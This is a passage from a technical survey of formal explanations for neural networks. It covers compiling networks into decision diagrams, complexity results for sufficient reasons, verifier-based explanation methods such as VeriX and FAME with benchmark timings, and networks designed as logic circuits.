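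According to Zhang and colleagues, methods based on decision diagrams could handle only this one-bit case in 2021, while solvers could already handle several bits. They also point out that quantisation can destroy properties of the original network. An explanation of the quantised network may therefore not hold for the original.

### Precise weights and wide layers

With yes/no inputs, the next obstacle is a neuron with many inputs and precise weights. De Colnet proved that some such neurons have no small circuit of any type considered here. Shi and colleagues report that the first version of their method used exact weights and could compile neurons with dozens of inputs. Rounding the weights raised the limit to hundreds.

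Many networks go far beyond that, including ones that researchers consider small. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested an image classifier with a layer of 128 neurons, each with 32,768 inputs. Even if all the weights were −1 or +1, the OBDD for one of these neurons could need 268 million test nodes.

Joining the 128 neurons' circuits is a separate problem for a compiler. The neurons all take the same inputs, so the number of cases to keep apart can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as in the width result for binarised networks. This affects fully connected networks and the deeper layers of ordinary convolutional networks.

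The hardness proofs use networks built to encode hard problems, so they don't show that any particular trained network lacks a small circuit. Some trained networks simplify, including the convolutional digit classifier with 256 pixels. But the practical limit on network size is still low. Zhang and colleagues' compiler failed on a fully connected network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons when it had to cover the whole input space.

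### Sequences of unlimited length

A recurrent network updates a hidden state with each symbol of a sequence, so the same network can process sequences of any length. For example, a network can count the a's and b's in a string with two ReLU neurons, each adding 1 for its letter, and output yes if there are more a's.

A finite machine with N states cannot decide correctly for every string whether it has more a's than b's. Among the strings a, aa, aaa and so on up to N + 1 letters, two must leave the machine in the same state. Suppose the shorter one has i letters. If we add i b's to both, the machine again ends in the same state for both, so it gives them the same answer. That answer is wrong for one of them, because the first string now has a tie and the second still has more a's.

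The impossibility disappears once the string length is fixed. For strings of exactly 100 letters, an OBDD needs 2,550 test nodes to check whether at least 51 are a's. A recurrent network with k step neurons has at most 2ᵏ hidden states, so it is a finite-state machine even when the length is not fixed. A compiler could handle the 1,024 states possible with ten neurons, but with 100 neurons the limit rises to about 10³⁰. Fast compilation therefore seems feasible for narrow recurrent networks, although nobody appears to have published explanations computed this way.

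### Attention and large vocabularies

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Their central component is attention. For a given query token, an attention head gives every token i a score sᵢ, then averages the tokens' values vᵢ with weights proportional to exp(sᵢ).

The exponentials look like an obstacle, but a single head would be easy to put into a familiar form. If it had to answer yes when a one-number average reaches T, then

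$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i}} \ge T \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i e^{s_i}(v_i - T) \ge 0.$$

For a fixed query, each token adds an amount that depends only on the token and its position. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm compiles classifiers of this kind, but with ten tokens besides the query and a vocabulary of 50,000, the size bound on the result is on the order of 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³ nodes.

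A real transformer also passes long lists of real numbers through many layers, instead of reducing each head's output to a yes or no. In each layer, a position can draw on many others. This combines the problems of precise numbers and shared inputs with features that have tens of thousands of values.

Nobody appears to have compiled a transformer exactly. A transformer with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so an exact circuit exists in principle, and no proof rules out a small circuit for a particular trained model. But transformer layers contain ordinary multilayer networks, whose explanation problems are hard in the worst case.

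Sufficient reasons might not be very useful for text anyway. The word "excellent" doesn't guarantee that a film review is positive if the other words can be anything, because they could include "far from". A reason that holds whatever the other words are might have to include most of the review.

Solvers do not yet handle these architectures either. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, test only ReLU feedforward networks, because these are easier to verify. They expect other architectures to require advances in verification, and say that text, because it is discrete, may require substantial changes to the methods. However, researchers worked with text before images when they first tried explanations restricted to a small region around an input.

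### How hard it is to explain a network without compiling it

If compilation is impractical, one can try to compute explanations from the network directly. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares the worst-case difficulty of this for three kinds of model with yes/no features. The first kind, free binary decision diagrams, test each feature at most once on a path, but the order can differ between paths, so they include both OBDDs and decision trees. The second kind, perceptrons, are single neurons with a step activation. The third kind, multilayer perceptrons, have ReLU neurons in the hidden layers and a step activation at the output.

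| Question | Free decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of accepted completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

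Multilayer networks are at least as hard as the other two on every question, because ReLU neurons can act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, 1 − x) is "not x", and max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) is the "and" of n inputs. Any logical circuit therefore converts into a ReLU network in polynomial time, so explaining these networks is at least as hard as explaining arbitrary circuits.

For the first row, Barceló and colleagues use the vertex cover problem: find the smallest set of points in a graph that includes at least one end of every line. Give the network one input per point and one hidden neuron per line,

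$$\max(0,\; 1 - x_u - x_v),$$

which outputs 1 only if both ends of the line are off. The network answers yes when all these outputs are 0. Starting with every point off, the fewest changes that lead to a yes are exactly the smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, that is two points.

Each hidden neuron in this network has only two inputs, both with weight −1, so small weights and small neurons don't make the problem easy. For a perceptron, by contrast, small whole-number weights allow exact counting in polynomial time, and even with large weights the count can be approximated efficiently with a guaranteed bound on the error. Barceló and colleagues show that neither is possible for multilayer networks under standard assumptions.

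Barceló and colleagues also looked for a difference between shallow and deep networks. Finding the fewest changes is already NP-hard with a few layers, so they used a finer theory that treats the number of allowed changes as a small, separate parameter. Under this theory, for instance, the problem is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the digits per weight are limited and an unproven assumption about complexity classes holds. This result gives little indication of how long the problem would take to solve for a particular network, and they call for an analysis that goes beyond the worst case.

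The same pattern holds when we ask how much an input can change without changing the decision. For example, the admitted applicant with all four features would still get in even if she had failed the exam and had applied before. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) shows that finding the largest such change takes polynomial time for perceptrons and free decision diagrams but is NP-complete for multilayer networks.

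### Checking one candidate explanation at a time

For a ReLU network, the usual alternative to compilation is a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the network's decision. VeriX, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2023, drops the pixels of an image one at a time, as Huang and colleagues do with features on a circuit. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether changing the values of that pixel and those already dropped, within a small radius, can change the label.

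Each check takes polynomial time on a circuit but is NP-complete for a verifier. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX needs one check for every feature. An image of 224 × 224 pixels would need 50,176 checks, and if each reached a one-minute time limit, a single explanation would take about 35 days.

A verifier first computes a range for each class's score. The check succeeds if the lowest score in the predicted class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range. If the ranges overlap, the verifier can pick a ReLU neuron whose sum may be positive or negative and treat the two cases separately, since the neuron is linear in each. The number of cases can double with every neuron it splits.

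Bassan and colleagues make the checks faster by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network has wider score ranges, which must contain those of the original, so any set of values that is sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. In their small example, the network has three inputs, 0, 1 and 1, and predicts class 2:

| Fixed inputs | Merging | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Result |
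|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | none | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| second and third | three neurons into one | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| third only | three neurons into one | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| third only | two neurons into one | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

This example simplifies the merging, but the full method uses bounds that are always valid. When the ranges overlap, the method looks for an input that changes the original network's decision. If it can't find one, it undoes some of the merging and tries again.

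They tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), with 100 images each for the average times. They also measured how often the explanations from Anchors, the sampling method, were in fact sufficient within the same radius:

| Dataset | Checking the original network | With merging | Anchors explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 25% |
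| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 3% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 17% |

Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the verified explanations took about 200 times as long for the digits and about 70,000 times as long for the traffic signs. But most of the Anchors explanations don't hold the prediction fixed when the other pixels change, as the name suggests they should.

The verified explanations are also limited, because they guarantee the label only for tiny changes. The radius was 0.01 for the digits and traffic signs and 0.001 for CIFAR-10. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, 0.01 is less than three of 255 grey levels. The size of the explanation also depends heavily on the radius. For the digits, the average rose from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012.

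*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) instead lets the remaining features take any value in their range. This guarantee is much stronger, and it is the closest counterpart to a sufficient reason on a compiled circuit.

### The largest networks so far

The largest network that De Palma and colleagues explain has about 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17.2 million parameters. One explanation took an average of 74 minutes for digits and 109 minutes for CIFAR-10, though they measured only three images of each. An explanation for a digit network with 20 ReLU neurons took 21 seconds. They took the large network from robustness research, where training had made it easier to verify.

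The explanations for the large network aren't known to be minimal. A digit explanation contained 457 of the 784 pixels on average. For 207 of them, the verifier found an input that changes the label, but it ran out of time on the other 249 or so, which may be unnecessary.

De Palma and colleagues keep these undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary while checking later pixels, which makes label changes easier to find. The standard method, which holds them fixed, took about four hours per digit on the same network and found no label changes, so every pixel in the explanation remained undecided.

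*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the pixel-by-pixel search by using a verifier that bounds each rival class's lead over the predicted class by a linear function of the pixels. Each released pixel can then add at most a known amount to the lead. The method releases pixels with small amounts for as long as the total is too small for a rival class to overtake the predicted one. It has to use the total because two pixels that are harmless separately can change the label together. Marques-Silva and colleagues explain a linear classifier in a similar way.

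On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. The explanations were slightly smaller, with 322 features instead of 338, but on a fully connected network for the same signs they were larger, with 333 instead of 313.

These explanations are minimal only relative to the approximate bounds. Confirming minimality with an exact verifier raised the time on the convolutional network to 138 seconds, so most of the speed-up comes from not guaranteeing minimality. Boumazouza and colleagues also report what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet (a deep network in which some connections skip layers) on CIFAR-10.

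*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Even so, the networks here are far larger than any that researchers have compiled, so a verifier is the better tool for producing one explanation of one image.

### Questions that a verifier leaves open

A verifier can determine whether any input in a region changes the label, but not how many do. Sampling can estimate the number, but it can easily miss rare errors. In one of Shih's regions, the network mislabelled 0.005% of the images, so a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no mislabelled images.

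Shi and colleagues rank such questions by difficulty. The easiest is whether any instance gets a yes, which is what SAT solvers normally decide. The next is whether most instances do. A harder one is whether someone who controls only some features can set them so that most combinations of the other features get a yes.

In the admissions example, suppose an applicant can choose the exam result and whether this is a first application, but not the other two features. If both choices are positive, the applicant is admitted in three of the four remaining cases, so the answer is yes. On SDDs with some further restrictions, even questions like this take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

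The complete reason is also out of reach for these verifier methods, because each run returns only one sufficient set. More runs can find others, but there may be exponentially many, and the method would still have to prove that none is missing.

### Networks designed as logic

One can train a network that is easy to write as a logical circuit, such as the truth-table networks mentioned earlier, instead of translating an ordinary network. Because these networks use small tables, precise weights are no longer an obstacle, whatever weights the filters had during training, but the networks are less accurate.

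In a differentiable logic gate network, each neuron takes two inputs, and training chooses which of the 16 possible two-input logic gates it should be. During training, each neuron is a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, so gradient-based methods work. Afterwards, only the gate with the largest weight remains. Felix Petersen and colleagues reported in 2024 that a convolutional version with 61 million gates reached 86.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while ordinary convolutional networks exceed 95%.

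These logic gate networks don't need their individual neurons compiled, but a compiler would still have to join the gates into an OBDD or SDD because they share inputs. Two-input gates are enough to build any logical circuit, so no general method can guarantee a small result. Nobody appears to have compiled a network of 61 million gates into a tractable circuit, and the attempt would probably fail because there are so many gates to join.

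Neural additive models use a separate small network for each feature and add up the outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses this structure to reduce the number of verifier checks needed for a minimal explanation from linear to logarithmic in the number of features, and each check involves only one of the small networks.

An additive model built from small networks, with discrete features and a yes/no output, adds a fixed amount for each feature value, as naive Bayes does. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm could therefore compile it, however complicated the networks are. The algorithm could not compile such a model with real-valued features, since the classifier x + y ≥ 1 is itself an additive model.
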